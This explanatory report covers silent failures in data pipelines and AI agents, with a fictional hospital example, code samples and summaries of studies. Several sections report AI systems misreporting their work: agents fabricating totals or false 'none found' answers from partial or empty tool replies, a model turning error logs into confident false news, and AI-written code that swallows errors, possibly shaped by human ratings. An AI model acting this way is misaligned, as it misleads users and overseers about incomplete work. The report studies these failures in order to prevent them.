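# Silent failure in AI data-processing pipelines: how skipped records produce incomplete results that look complete

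## What a silent failure in a data pipeline is

A data pipeline is a sequence of automated steps that takes in records, transforms them and passes them on. A record is one unit of data that somebody should be able to account for afterwards, such as a laboratory result, a referral or a letter. In a silent failure, something goes wrong but the system reports success and nobody receives a usable signal of the problem. In a loud failure, the system shows an error message, stops or explicitly reports what is missing.

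In one common silent failure, the software skips a record it cannot handle and continues to the end. The output has the right columns and format, so a reader cannot tell from it that records are missing. Programmers have written code that behaves this way for decades. Language models now write such code too, and some process the data themselves.

### Errors, exceptions and agents

A program sometimes reaches an instruction it cannot carry out, because a file does not exist, a network connection drops, or the instruction needs a number and gets text. In many programming languages, the program then raises an exception, which means it abandons the instruction and jumps to the error handling, the code the programmer wrote for such cases. If there is none, the program stops and prints an error message. Errors in these languages are therefore visible by default, and skipping a record silently takes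 a few lines of code that a person or a model had to write.

When a record fails, a pipeline can end the whole run, move the record to a quarantine (a store that keeps failed records for repair or review) and report the move, or drop the record without reporting it. Leaving out a failed record and processing the next one is called skip-and-continue. It becomes a silent failure only when the people who rely on the output never learn that the record was left out.

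An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The model only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing a structured request, such as the name of a database search and the search terms. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs the request and puts the result into the text that the model reads next. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) points out that the agent's answer can therefore only be as good as the tool results. A record can drop out in the database, in the harness, in a script that the model wrote, or when the model reads a long result.

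### A running example

In a fictional example, a hospital asks an agent to read laboratory results and list the patients who have critical values, meaning values so far from normal that a patient may need treatment at once. The hospital receives 400 results a day for 25 days, for a total of 10,000, and 500 of them are critical.

An analyser in intensive care sends its values to the system as text, such as "6.9 mmol/L" for a potassium level, while the other machines send only the number. The agent's code tries to convert the text to a number, fails, and skips the result. This happens 8 times a day, or 200 times over the 25 days. Because the analyser serves very sick patients, 100 of the skipped results are critical. The agent lists only the other 400 critical results but reports "all results processed".

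The hospital's position would differ a good deal with the way the code responds to the unreadable results:

| Response | What the wards receive | What the staff learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | No list until someone repairs the conversion | An error message identifies the result that stopped the run |
| Quarantine and report | A list of 400 critical results | 200 results from one analyser await review |
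| Skip silently | A list of 400 critical results | "All results processed" |

Quarantine and silent skipping produce the same list, but with quarantine, the report includes a sentence saying that some records were set aside. Whether anyone looks for the other 100 critical results depends on that sentence.

### Missing records, wrong values and data that nobody collected

A missing record is different from a wrong value. St. Olaf College's *Fault tolerance* makes the same distinction for computer networks, between omission failures, in which the system leaves out a step such as sending a message, and response failures, in which a server does something incorrectly, such as sending a wrong value. If the hospital's conversion had turned 6.9 into 69, a nurse could see the absurd potassium level on the list and question it, but when the conversion skips the result, there is nothing on the list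 to question.

Data that nobody collected are also different from skipped records. If no one drew a patient's blood, no result exists in the analyser or its export, and no check on the pipeline can find one. The 200 skipped results are still in the export, so reconciliation would find them. Reconciliation means checking that every record that entered a step left it with a known outcome.

Software often fails to distinguish data that do not exist from data it could not read. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a backup that failed for 60 days on a computer running a personal-assistant agent. The operating system denied both scheduled jobs and the diagnostic tools access to an external disk. The tools returned empty output, which the diagnosis pipeline recorded as normal.

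A missing record can also lead to a wrong value later. Suppose a manager asks the agent how many critical results the hospital had. The agent counts its list and answers 400, but the true figure is 500. That is a fabricated answer, a wrong or unsupported value asserted as fact, even though the agent invented none of the entries it counted.

Both faults can start outside the agent, in the services that supply its data. Programs request data from these services through an API, an agreed format for requests and replies. Each reply over the web carries a status code, and 200 means success. Dip and colleagues sent plausible mistaken requests to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored a misnamed search filter and returned a wrong value, the count for the unfiltered search, with status 200 and no warning. That count was up to 691 times too large. When asked for more records per page than they allow,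 6 of the 14 APIs that could be tested sent fewer records, again with status 200 and no error. Such a response is partial data, because it is well formed but contains only some of the records requested. An agent that accepts it as complete on first contact, without a retry or a flag, commits what the later sections call silent ingestion. Dip and colleagues did not measure how often agents make such mistaken requests.

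### Fail-fast design and error hiding

Engineers who wanted dependable computers adopted an early rule against silent failure. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985), a technical report from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, describes this rule as fail-fast design. A fail-fast module checks all its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and either works correctly or detects the fault, signals failure and stops. A module that stops at once cannot pass bad data to other modules, and the signal lets a spare module take over.

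The spare matters to the argument because Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software are transient, so the same operation usually succeeds on a second try. In that case, stopping delays the work by a few seconds. Retrying would not help with the intensive-care results, because "6.9 mmol/L" is still text on the second try and a spare copy of the same code would also fail on it. A strictly fail-fast version of the hospital's pipeline would halt on the first day and stay halted until a person changed the code.

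Error hiding, or error swallowing, is the opposite habit, in which a program catches an exception and continues without recording it, acting on it or reporting it to any other part of the system. Programmers regard it as bad practice, but it is tempting when a program must not crash. Wu found a case in the software meant to check the assistant's health. A summary function counted failed checks but left out those that had crashed, because they carried a different label, so the audit reported that every rule held.

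An error can also lose so much detail before it reaches a person that they can't act on it, which Wu calls dilution. For example, an evening news digest failed for two days because daytime jobs had used up a free quota at a backup provider. The provider's reply included this cause, but three successive pieces of software each passed on less of it, and the final message was "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Wu therefore counts a failure as silent when its error signal never reaches a human "in actionable form". The definition at the head of this section includes the word "usable" for the same reason.

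Wu's evidence comes from 22 incidents over eight weeks in one system. The operator and an AI collaborator classified them without independent annotators, and the same AI drafted the paper. The incidents are good evidence of how errors disappear, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

A system can lose work even without a careless exception handler. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) compares ways of building agents that must cope with broken tools. One of its agents was built with LangGraph, a framework that lays out an agent's steps as a graph. In 3 of the 19 test scenarios, this agent met a combination of failures that its design did not cover. It dropped a step and continued without crashing, raising an error or logging a warning. The paper promotes a competing design and the test is small, so the proportion means little.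 The behaviour is the agent's equivalent of a swallowed exception, and according to the paper it can be detected only by comparing what the agent did with what it should have done.

### The other meaning of "silent"

In distributed computing, "fail-silent" has nearly the opposite meaning. *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems* (Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues, 1996) defines a fail-silent node as a self-checking one that either functions correctly or stops functioning after it detects an internal failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al.), which sets out the field's standard vocabulary, similarly defines a silent failure as one in which the system delivers no service. If the hospital's pipeline were fail-silent, it would send the wards no list, and somebody would presumably notice that it was missing.

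Avizienis et al. call a failure signaled when a detecting mechanism notices the loss and warns the user, and unsignaled when it does not. The agent's incomplete list in the running example is an unsignaled failure. They say a system is in a degraded mode when it delivers reduced service and tells its users so. Quarantine with an honest report is a degraded mode. In the rest of this report, "silent failure" keeps the meaning given at the start, a failure in which the system continues to deliver output and reports success.

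### Gray failure

The monitoring of large computer systems has its own version of the problem. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, drew on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service and concluded that most of them involved neither a clean crash nor a clean recovery. The typical case was a component that worked badly while the system's failure detector took it to be healthy. (The name refers to the colour and not to Jim Gray.)

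A simple case involves a heartbeat, a short message that a component sends at intervals to show that it is running. If the part that answers users' requests gets stuck but the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the monitor reports the component as healthy while every user waits. Azure had similar incidents. Some virtual machines, simulated computers that customers rent, had severe network problems, caused for instance by a driver bug. Their heartbeats took a local route that avoided the faulty connection, so the managing software detected no problem until a customer complained.

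Huang and colleagues trace such cases to differential observability, a difference between what a system's users and its monitor observe. They define gray failure as a state in which at least one user observes that the system is unhealthy while the monitor observes that it is healthy. The hospital's pipeline meets the second condition, since a monitor that checks whether the job finished, whether any exception went uncaught and whether the list exists would report success on all 25 days.

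The first half is doubtful, which weakens the comparison. A customer whose machine has lost its network knows that something is wrong, but a doctor reading a list of critical results gets no sign that some are missing. Huang and colleagues classify a case where neither user nor monitor observes a problem as healthy, or at most as a minor latent fault. A silently incomplete list would stay in that category until an outside event exposed it, such as a patient's deterioration or a call from the laboratory. Patients can come to harm during that time, so a definition based on what people observe leaves out the worst period.

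Language models can widen the gap further. In one of Wu's incidents, error messages ended up in a store meant for notes. The model read them and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at the software company Hugging Face, which the system sent to its user as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. The follow-up paper, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), distinguishes this from gray failure, in which the observer lacks a signal rather than receiving a counterfeit one. The message "All results processed" is a milder example of a counterfeit signal when the pipeline has skipped records.

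### Why skipping is often reasonable

Skip-and-continue is not a mistake in itself, because large datasets nearly always contain a few malformed records, and a pipeline that stopped for each one would seldom finish. Google built skipping into MapReduce, its system for spreading one job over many machines. As described in Google's slide *Refinement*, a machine that crashes on a record sends the record's number to the coordinating machine. After two crashes on the same record, the coordinator tells the next machine to skip it. Fixing the bug is the best solution, according to the slide, but is not always possible, for instance when the bug is in a library that somebody else wrote.

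Hadoop, a widely used system of the same type, defaults to the cautious setting and does not skip bad data, according to Packt's *Enabling MapReduce jobs to skip bad records*. A programmer has to turn skipping on and set a limit, which is 100 records in Packt's example. When losing bad records is unacceptable, the same mechanism can find them and log them for review.

Spring's *Configuring Skip Logic*, the manual page for a common Java tool, leaves the decision to skip a bad record to someone who understands the data and what they mean. It gives the examples of a money transfer, which has to be completely accurate, and a list of vendors, where one badly formatted entry probably does no harm. Laboratory results from intensive care are surely more like the money transfer. In the running example, though, nobody with that understanding made the decision. It resulted from a line of error handling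 that treated every unreadable value alike.

Even so, stopping the pipeline would have served the hospital poorly. On an average day 16 critical results came through correctly, and a halt over 8 unreadable results would have withheld all 16 from the wards. A limit on skips would not have helped much either, since the daily runs would never have reached a limit of 100. The pipeline needed to report what it skipped. Manning's *Implementing bulletproof jobs* allows a job to skip any number of malformed lines, provided that it logs what did not get into the database so that someone can act on it. For the hospital, one line a day would have been enough, stating that 392 of 400 results were read and that 8 from the intensive-care analyser were unreadable because their values arrived as text.

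## How processing code drops a record and carries on

The fault in the hospital's pipeline is two lines of Python. In the loop below, `results` holds one day's 400 laboratory results, and the function `is_critical` compares a value with the limits for its test.

```python
critical = []
for result in results:
    try:
        value = float(result["value"])
    except ValueError:
        continue
    if is_critical(result["test"], value):
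        critical.append(result)
print("All results processed")
```

The function `float` turns text such as "4.1" into a number, but it raises an exception called ValueError on "6.9 mmol/L". The `except` line catches the exception, and `continue` moves the loop on to the next result without recording the failure. The loop skips the day's 8 text results this way, and the list has 16 critical results when it should have 20. The program prints the same closing message whenever the loop reaches its end, and would print it even if all 400 conversions had failed.

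The next version records an outcome for each result:

```python
from collections import Counter

critical = []
outcomes = {}
for result in results:
    try:
        value = float(result["value"])
    except ValueError:
        outcomes[result["id"]] = "unreadable"
        continue
    if is_critical(result["test"], value):
        critical.append(result)
        outcomes[result["id"]] = "critical"
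    else:
        outcomes[result["id"]] = "not critical"
print(len(results), "received:", Counter(outcomes.values()))
```

The wards still get the same 16 results, but the last line now shows that 400 results were received: 376 not critical, 16 critical and 8 unreadable. The three counts have to add up to 400, a small case of reconciliation. Someone can use the identifiers in `outcomes` to look up the 8 unreadable results.

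Both loops catch only ValueError. Programmers often write `except Exception` instead, which catches nearly every kind of error, including mistakes in the program itself. If a software update to one analyser renamed the field "value" to "result", the loops above would stop with an error at the first affected record because "value" would be missing. With the broader catch, the first loop would skip every result from that analyser and still print "All results processed".

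### Parsers that discard rows or blank out values

A record can also disappear before the loop starts. Laboratory exports are often CSV files, which are plain text with one record per line and commas between the fields. A parser turns the file into a table, and its settings determine what happens to lines that do not fit the table.

By default, the Python library pandas raises an exception when it reads a bad line, but it can be set to skip the line with or without a warning. It counts a line as bad only if the line has too many fields, for example because somebody typed the comment "haemolysed, repeat" without quotation marks and the comma split it in two. The value "6.9 mmol/L" is a single field, so even the strict default would not have caught the hospital's fault.

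Apache Spark, a system for processing large datasets on many machines, has three modes for handling malformed records. Microsoft's *Read and write CSV files* explains them using the example of text in a column that should hold numbers, as in the hospital's case. In the table, a null marks a missing value.

| Spark mode | Action on "6.9 mmol/L" | Visible output for the day |
|---|---|---|
| PERMISSIVE (the default) | Puts a null in the value field | 400 rows, 8 of them without a value |
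| DROPMALFORMED | Drops the line | 392 rows |
| FAILFAST | Aborts the reading | An error and no table |

The default keeps every row, but a filter such as "potassium above 6.0" does not select a null, so the 8 results drop out one step later even though the table still has 400 rows. Spark can keep the original text in an extra column if the programmer has declared one. Apache Spark's official manual page, *CSV Files*, states that without this column Spark "drops corrupt records during parsing". This seems to conflict with Microsoft's account, in which the row stays, so an engineer who relies on the default should test it on a file with one bad row.

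According to the manual page, Spark normally parses only the columns a query needs, so the set of corrupt records can change with the query. In DROPMALFORMED mode, a query for patient numbers alone could return 400 rows, while a query for both patient numbers and values returns 392 from the same file. A quick row count would then show 400 rows and give no sign that the second query drops eight of them.

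Spark and pandas also differ in which lines they treat as malformed. Spark does not treat a line with too many or too few fields as corrupt, but discards the extra fields or fills the missing ones with nulls. The line with the unquoted comment would therefore stop pandas, while Spark would keep the line and drop its last field. Moving a pipeline from one tool to the other changes which records go missing, even if the data stays the same.

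Some values disappear because they look like a code for "no data". By default, pandas reads "NA", "N/A", "NULL" and "None" as missing. If a laboratory abbreviates sodium as "NA", every sodium result loses the name of its test, and a later step that selects results by test name skips them all.

The lenient modes exist because strict parsing was inconvenient. Spark's reader for JSON, another text format, used to fail whenever some documents were malformed. An entry in Apache Spark's issue tracker describes these failures as a problem and lists the same three modes for JSON.

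### Joins, limits and pages

A join combines two tables by matching a field they share. The hospital might join its results to a table of beds to find out which ward should receive each result. An inner join, the default for JOIN in the database language SQL, keeps only rows that have a match in both tables. If the hospital opens six new beds and nobody adds them to the bed table, the join drops every result from those beds. The output has the right columns and slightly fewer rows. The code raises no exception, because an inner join is supposed to leave out unmatched rows. A left join would keep every result and leave the ward blank where it found no match.

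Limits also drop records without an error. A programmer testing the pipeline might set the pandas option `nrows` to 300, so that it reads only the first 300 rows of a file, and forget to remove the limit. From then on, the last 100 results of each day would never enter the table.

Pagination means sending a long answer in pages. The receiving program requests one page after another and needs a rule for when to stop. A common rule is to treat a page with fewer records than requested as the last one. This works only if the service uses the requested page size, and some services that Dip and colleagues tested did not. If the hospital's code asks for 200 results per page but the service never sends more than 100, the code treats the first page as the last and stops with 100 of the day's 400 results. Requesting pages until one comes back empty would avoid this particular mistake.

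### The Veterans Affairs contract script

A length limit can also cut off part of a single record. This happened in 2025 in a script that reviewed contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, wrote the script with help from AI and finished a first version on his second day in the job (ProPublica, 2025). The script gave each contract to a language model twice, first to extract details such as the contract's value and then to classify whether it was "munchable", Lavingia's word for a contract the VA could cancel.

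ProPublica obtained the code and found that in both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. In the prompt ProPublica published, the expression `text[:10000]` cuts the text, and a comment beside it gives the model's length limit as the reason. Experts pointed out that OpenAI's models could take inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia said he had to use an older model for which the VA already had a contract.

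Python raises no exception when a program shortens a text this way. The model receives only the opening pages of a long contract, but its verdict has the same form as one based on a complete two-page contract. Comparing the number of contracts with the number of verdicts would not reveal the problem either, because every contract gets a verdict.

The cut probably affected what the model flagged. It was told to flag contracts related to diversity programmes but flagged very few for that reason, and procurement experts told ProPublica that such information is very unlikely to appear in the first few pages. For one contract, the model marked every field "not found" but still labelled the contract munchable, on the assumption that it was for administrative or support services. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients. ProPublica does not establish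 whether the missing details came after the 10,000th character.

It is also unclear how much harm the truncation did. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. But the script had other serious faults, including vague instructions and misread contract values, so no particular cancellation can be attributed to the truncation. Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review, and the VA described multiple reviews by its staff. A reviewer who did not know about the limit could have noticed that the model had missed most of a contract only by comparing the contract with the verdict.

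### Retries that run out and quarantines nobody reads

Many faults in mature software go away on a second try, as Gray conjectured, so programs commonly repeat a failed request a few times. The trouble starts when the last attempt fails too. The function below asks for a ward's results up to three times and waits two seconds after each failure:

```python
def fetch_results(ward):
    for attempt in range(3):
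        try:
            return request_results(ward)
        except ConnectionError:
            time.sleep(2)
    return []
```

If the network is down for a minute, all three attempts fail and the function returns an empty list. It also returns an empty list when the ward had no tests that day, so the rest of the program handles both cases the same way. Raising an exception after the third failure would distinguish them.

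Quarantining a failed record is better than dropping it, but only if somebody checks the quarantine. Databricks, a company whose data platform runs on Spark, describes a setting that collects mismatched fields in an extra column, together with the path of the file they came from. This setting would keep the text "6.9 mmol/L", so a person could repair the record later. But if no query or report reads that column, the wards are no better off until somebody suspects a problem and investigates.

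### Mishandled errors before AI

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and analysing data. It classed the 48 that affected all or most users as catastrophic. In 92% of these, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it incorrectly.

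In an article on the same study, Yuan and colleagues (2015) attribute 25% of the catastrophic failures to code that ignored an error. They include handlers that only log the error, which seems reasonable because the median failure in their sample came with 824 log messages, and an error is easy to miss among that many.

In the database HBase, a programmer had left an error handler empty except for the comment "Will never happen". The error could happen when a number grew too large for its storage, and ignoring it could have lost data. In the file system HDFS, the code that recovered recent changes after a restart ignored errors, which could have caused silent data loss.

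The study does not show how common silent loss is, because its sample contains only failures that users reported and so excludes any loss that nobody noticed. Unexpected terminations were the largest group, with 74 of the 198 cases, while 44 involved incorrect results and 40 involved actual or potential data loss. Its findings also don't support stopping at every error. Another 8% of the catastrophic failures occurred because a handler caught too broad a class of exceptions and shut down the entire cluster over a minor one.

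Yuan and colleagues also built a checker called Aspirator that searches code for three kinds of exception handler: those that are empty or only write to a log, those that abort the system on an overly general exception, and those that still contain a "TODO" or "FIXME" note. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, along with 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the findings to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. One developer objected, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception."

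### Does AI-written code hide more errors?

Language models learn programming largely from code people wrote, so they presumably pick up some of these habits. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) suggests that later training makes the habits worse. AI companies train models partly on human ratings of their output. Suppose a rater tries two versions of a script on a file with one malformed row. One version stops with an error, and the other skips the row and prints a result. A rater who does not check the rows will probably prefer the second, and after many such ratings the model may learn to write code that keeps going. Parris calls this the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis.

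To look for the pattern, Parris built a scanner that searches code for signs of hidden failure, such as swallowed exceptions and success messages after a failed operation. The main comparison covers 955 files from AI coding agents and 955 files attributed to people, matched by programming language and size. The scanner reported 0.435 high-severity findings per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, a ratio of 1.80. An earlier pilot with 300 files per group had found a ratio of 1.32. The results by language varied a good deal between the two:

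| High-severity findings per file | Pilot, AI | Pilot, human | Main comparison, AI | Main comparison, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.224 |

In Python, the language of the hospital's loop, the pilot showed practically no difference between AI-written and human-written files, but the main comparison showed more than twice as many findings in the AI-written files. The AI rate nearly tripled between the two comparisons while the human rate barely changed, even though both sets of AI files came from AIDev, a collection of code changes by AI agents. A few files can have a large effect on such averages. In the pilot, a single human-written TypeScript file accounted for 22 of that group's 32 high-severity findings. The direction of the main result is therefore more believable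 than the exact ratio.

The scanner counted 263 swallowed exceptions in the AI files, 42% more than the 185 in the human files. That is the largest gap among the individual checks Parris lists, and the most relevant one here. But these are raw scanner counts, and Parris acknowledges that some flagged code is harmless in context. Yuan and colleagues' findings are firmer because developers confirmed most of the bugs they reported. Parris also did not match the files by type of software. If agents wrote more code that calls outside services, for example, their files would contain more error handling, both good and bad.

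The proposed explanation has weaker support than the difference itself. If training rewarded the appearance of success in general, AI-written code should also do worse on the related checks, but the two groups were about level on return values that do not distinguish "nothing found" from "failed" (30 cases against 32), on scattered fallback behaviour (33 against 35) and on degraded output presented with unwarranted confidence (43 against 45). Parris accepts that the data do not support a uniform effect. The direct test would give the same programming tasks to a model before and after training on human feedback, which Parris leaves for future work. Until somebody runs that test, imitation of human code and differences in the kind of software remain plausible explanations.

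Parris is the sole author and built the scanner around a pattern he had already noticed in AI-written code, so an independent replication would be very valuable. He mentions earlier research that found more empty exception handlers in AI-written code, but doesn't name a study for that finding.

A second model may not review such code reliably. Parris gave three files to a language model. The scanner had marked 22 checks as failed, and the model marked 17 of them as passed. Some of those 17 may have been false alarms by the scanner, and three files is a very small sample.

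Tests can also catch the fault, but agents have often been poor at writing them. In *OmniCode*, Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write tests that pass on a correct repair and fail on plausible but wrong ones. The best score in any of three programming languages was 25.0%. The benchmark does not cover exception handling specifically, and newer models may do better. For the hospital's loop, a useful test would include a value like "6.9 mmol/L" and check that the result appears somewhere in the output. If a test contains only clean numbers, the silent version of the loop passes because both versions produce the correct list.

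## What agents do when a tool returns partial data

The hospital's results can be lost in the code that processes them, but they can also be missing from the data that arrives. Suppose the agent requests the day's results from the laboratory's system through an API instead of reading an exported file. The system can leave out half of them and still return status 200, which signals success. The code has no exception to catch, so the agent has to judge from the reply itself whether anything is wrong.

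### Filters that a service ignores or misunderstands

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four requests to a commercial service that searches a database of people. All four requests asked for vice presidents, and three asked for those at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The requests differed only in how they wrote the rank and the company size. Every reply had status 200 and no error field.

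| Rank in the request | Company size in the request | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

The first request follows the service's conventions, with "vp" for the rank and a comma between the two ends of the range. In the second, the service did not recognise "vice_president" and found nobody, so the reply looks as if companies of this size had no vice presidents. In the third, the hyphen made the service ignore the company size. This is evident from the fourth request, which has no size filter and returns exactly the same number.

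An agent that sent only the third request would receive 160,884 well-formed records, most of them from companies of the wrong size, and would have no other results to compare them with. Li and colleagues consider this more dangerous than the empty reply, which at least looks odd to a careful reader.

The hospital's agent could run into either problem. If it asks for results from "ICU" and the laboratory files that ward under "ITU", a lenient system returns an empty list, and the agent may tell the ward there are no critical results.

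Software can stop such requests if it has a list of the allowed values. Many services publish a schema, a machine-readable description of the parameters (the named settings of a request) they accept. If the schema lists "vp" as an allowed rank but not "vice_president", a program can reject a request that uses "vice_president" and name the valid terms. A program can't enforce the terms if they appear only in text written for people.

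Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 API descriptions from a public directory. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of allowed values, and 15.2% had any limit that software could check. Some of the other 84.8% are harmless, since a free-text search term needs no list of allowed values. More tellingly, 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule in prose that their schema left out.

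The researchers then tested live services. They took valid requests and changed a parameter's value in ways a language model plausibly might, for example by using a synonym, different capitals or another range format. They compared each reply with the replies to two other versions of the request, one with a valid value and one without the parameter. If the altered request returned the same records as the request without the parameter, the service had dropped the filter.

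Researchers scored 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. They set aside the cases in which a service interpreted the altered value correctly. In the remaining cases, all 111 requests that broke a machine-checkable rule produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently.

This contrast comes partly from the set-up. All the requests went through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through one interface. Monid's own schema check produced 110 of the 111 errors, so those requests never reached the vendors. The errors therefore show that a check works when it has a rule to apply, but they are little evidence of how the vendors would have behaved. The 44 silent failures do reflect the vendors' behaviour, but only for cheap, read-only services available through Monid.

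All four authors list Monid as an affiliation and disclose the conflict of interest. They correctly argue that the findings are unflattering to the vendors behind Monid's interface, but their main recommendation, to put the rules where software can check them, also favours a company that checks requests.

Dip and colleagues, whose paper proposes a safeguard against such failures, queried 15 public research APIs independently of Monid and found at least one silent fault in 11 of them. Besides the ignored filter names and shortened pages already mentioned, they found that Europe PMC, GitHub's search and iNaturalist dropped a filter when its value contained a typing error, such as a bad date.

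A service can report some invalid requests but not others. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical studies, returned an error for misnamed filters, but when a request asked for too many records per page, it sent fewer and reported success. A developer who tests the registry with a misspelled filter name could wrongly conclude that it always reports problems.

Both groups made their mistakes on purpose, so the share of everyday agent requests that fail this way remains unknown.

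### An empty reply and what the user hears

Li and colleagues also gave twelve language models ordinary questions to answer with these services. The hardest filter was a person's department. Its description gave only one of the eighteen accepted terms, "executive". The service accepted "hr" but returned nobody for "human_resources", and it had no entry for "engineering". In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the service did not accept. When the researchers added the accepted terms to the schema, the failures fell to 0 of 89, so the models could use the right term once they had seen it.

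In another test, each model received the real reply and could call the tool again before answering. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with no records. The model tried another value in 11 of those 94 (12%), and none of the 11 succeeded. One model looking for information security staff tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service lists them under "it". Another model removed the department filter after two failures and received 42,619,384 records from all departments.

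In 41% of the 94 runs, the model's final answer was a false negative, either that no such people existed or that their number was zero. One model answered, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12% of the runs, the model made up a figure, such as 120,000 people in human resources.

Most answers contained some caution, for instance that the database might be incomplete or the filter value wrong, but in 28% of the runs the model gave the false negative without any. The 12% counts only runs in which the model tried another value, so it probably understates how often a model suspected a problem. But when the model only adds a caution, it leaves the checking to a user who has never seen the request.

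These rates apply to a trap the researchers chose because its accepted terms were hidden. Two other vendors returned no empty replies of this kind in 384 attempts. However, one of them described the condition of a car as "used or new", although its service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When a user asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and received a plausible list of the wrong cars. The request was valid and the reply matched it, so only someone who compared the list with the user's original question could see the mistake.

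### A truncated table and a wrong total

A careful agent has a reason to hesitate when a tool returns an empty list, but may not when it returns half a table. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested how agents respond to partial tables in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. In one run, an agent had to total the revenue in a table, which was $48,750. The tool returned half of the rows without an error, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

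The agent added correctly. The rows it received total $32,000, but the missing rows hold another $16,750, about a third of the revenue. Adding the rows again would give the same answer, each number in the sum comes from the tool, and the total is plausible. To find the error, someone would have to know how many rows the table should have or read the table using another method.

Kaynar and colleagues built a testbed for such cases with real files, real databases, a local web server and a command line. If a file is off limits, for example, the operating system itself blocks access. Each of the 30 tasks needs a minimum of two to seven tool calls and has a second route to the right answer. The researchers planted one fault per run at a chosen tool call. Some faults, such as a locked database, cleared on half of the retries, while others, including partial data, never cleared.

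Four agents completed 2,100 runs that each included a planned fault. A separate model compared each final answer with the known correct one and labeled it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. An honest failure meant that the agent either reported the data as unavailable or gave no result.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
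| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File or record not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Agents fabricated answers more than twice as often with partial data as with any other fault. A refused permission was much harder to work around, and few agents reached the right answer, but most of those that failed admitted they had.

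The 38.3% figure for partial data corresponds to 124 fabricated answers in 324 runs. Some of the web replies in this group contained altered numbers, so not every case involved missing records. The fault occurred in 307 runs, but in 84 of these it left the reply unchanged, for instance because the reply had only one row. If all 124 fabricated answers came from the other 223 runs, in which the data changed, the rate among those runs would be 56%. The true rate for damaged data probably lies between 38.3% and 56%.

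The agents also differed from one another:

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

According to Kaynar and colleagues, the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, compared with 3.8% for the model. Both shares are small, so much depends on the task and on chance. The claim is better supported for partial data alone, which was the worst fault for all four agents. Even DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of them, fabricated an answer in 27.2% of its partial-data runs.

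The percentages are a poor guide to how often a current top model would fail, because there were only thirty tasks and none of the four agents was among the strongest models of 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, which graded the answers, was more capable than any of them. The differences between faults are more informative, because the same agents faced all nine.

### Changing only the content of the reply

The comparison between faults is weakened because different faults affected different tools and tasks, and a task with a hidden table may be harder than one with a locked file. Kaynar and colleagues therefore reran 27 tasks with the fault at the same tool call each time, changing only the content of the tool's reply. The agent received a misleading partial result, an empty but valid result, or a statement that the data were unavailable.

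The agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial results, 19.8% with empty results and 16.0% with a refusal. They were also right less often with half the data (42.0%) than with a refusal (60.5%). The refusal may have sent them to the second route, while the partial result gave them no reason to look for it. The effect varied between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated 25% of its answers with partial data and none after a refusal, whereas Llama-3.1-8B fabricated 37% with partial data and 33% after a refusal.

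Agents fabricated about as often after an empty result as after a refusal, even though the empty result, like the partial one, arrived as a success. The success status alone therefore can't explain the high fabrication rate for partial data. The agents also needed something in the reply that they could turn into an answer.

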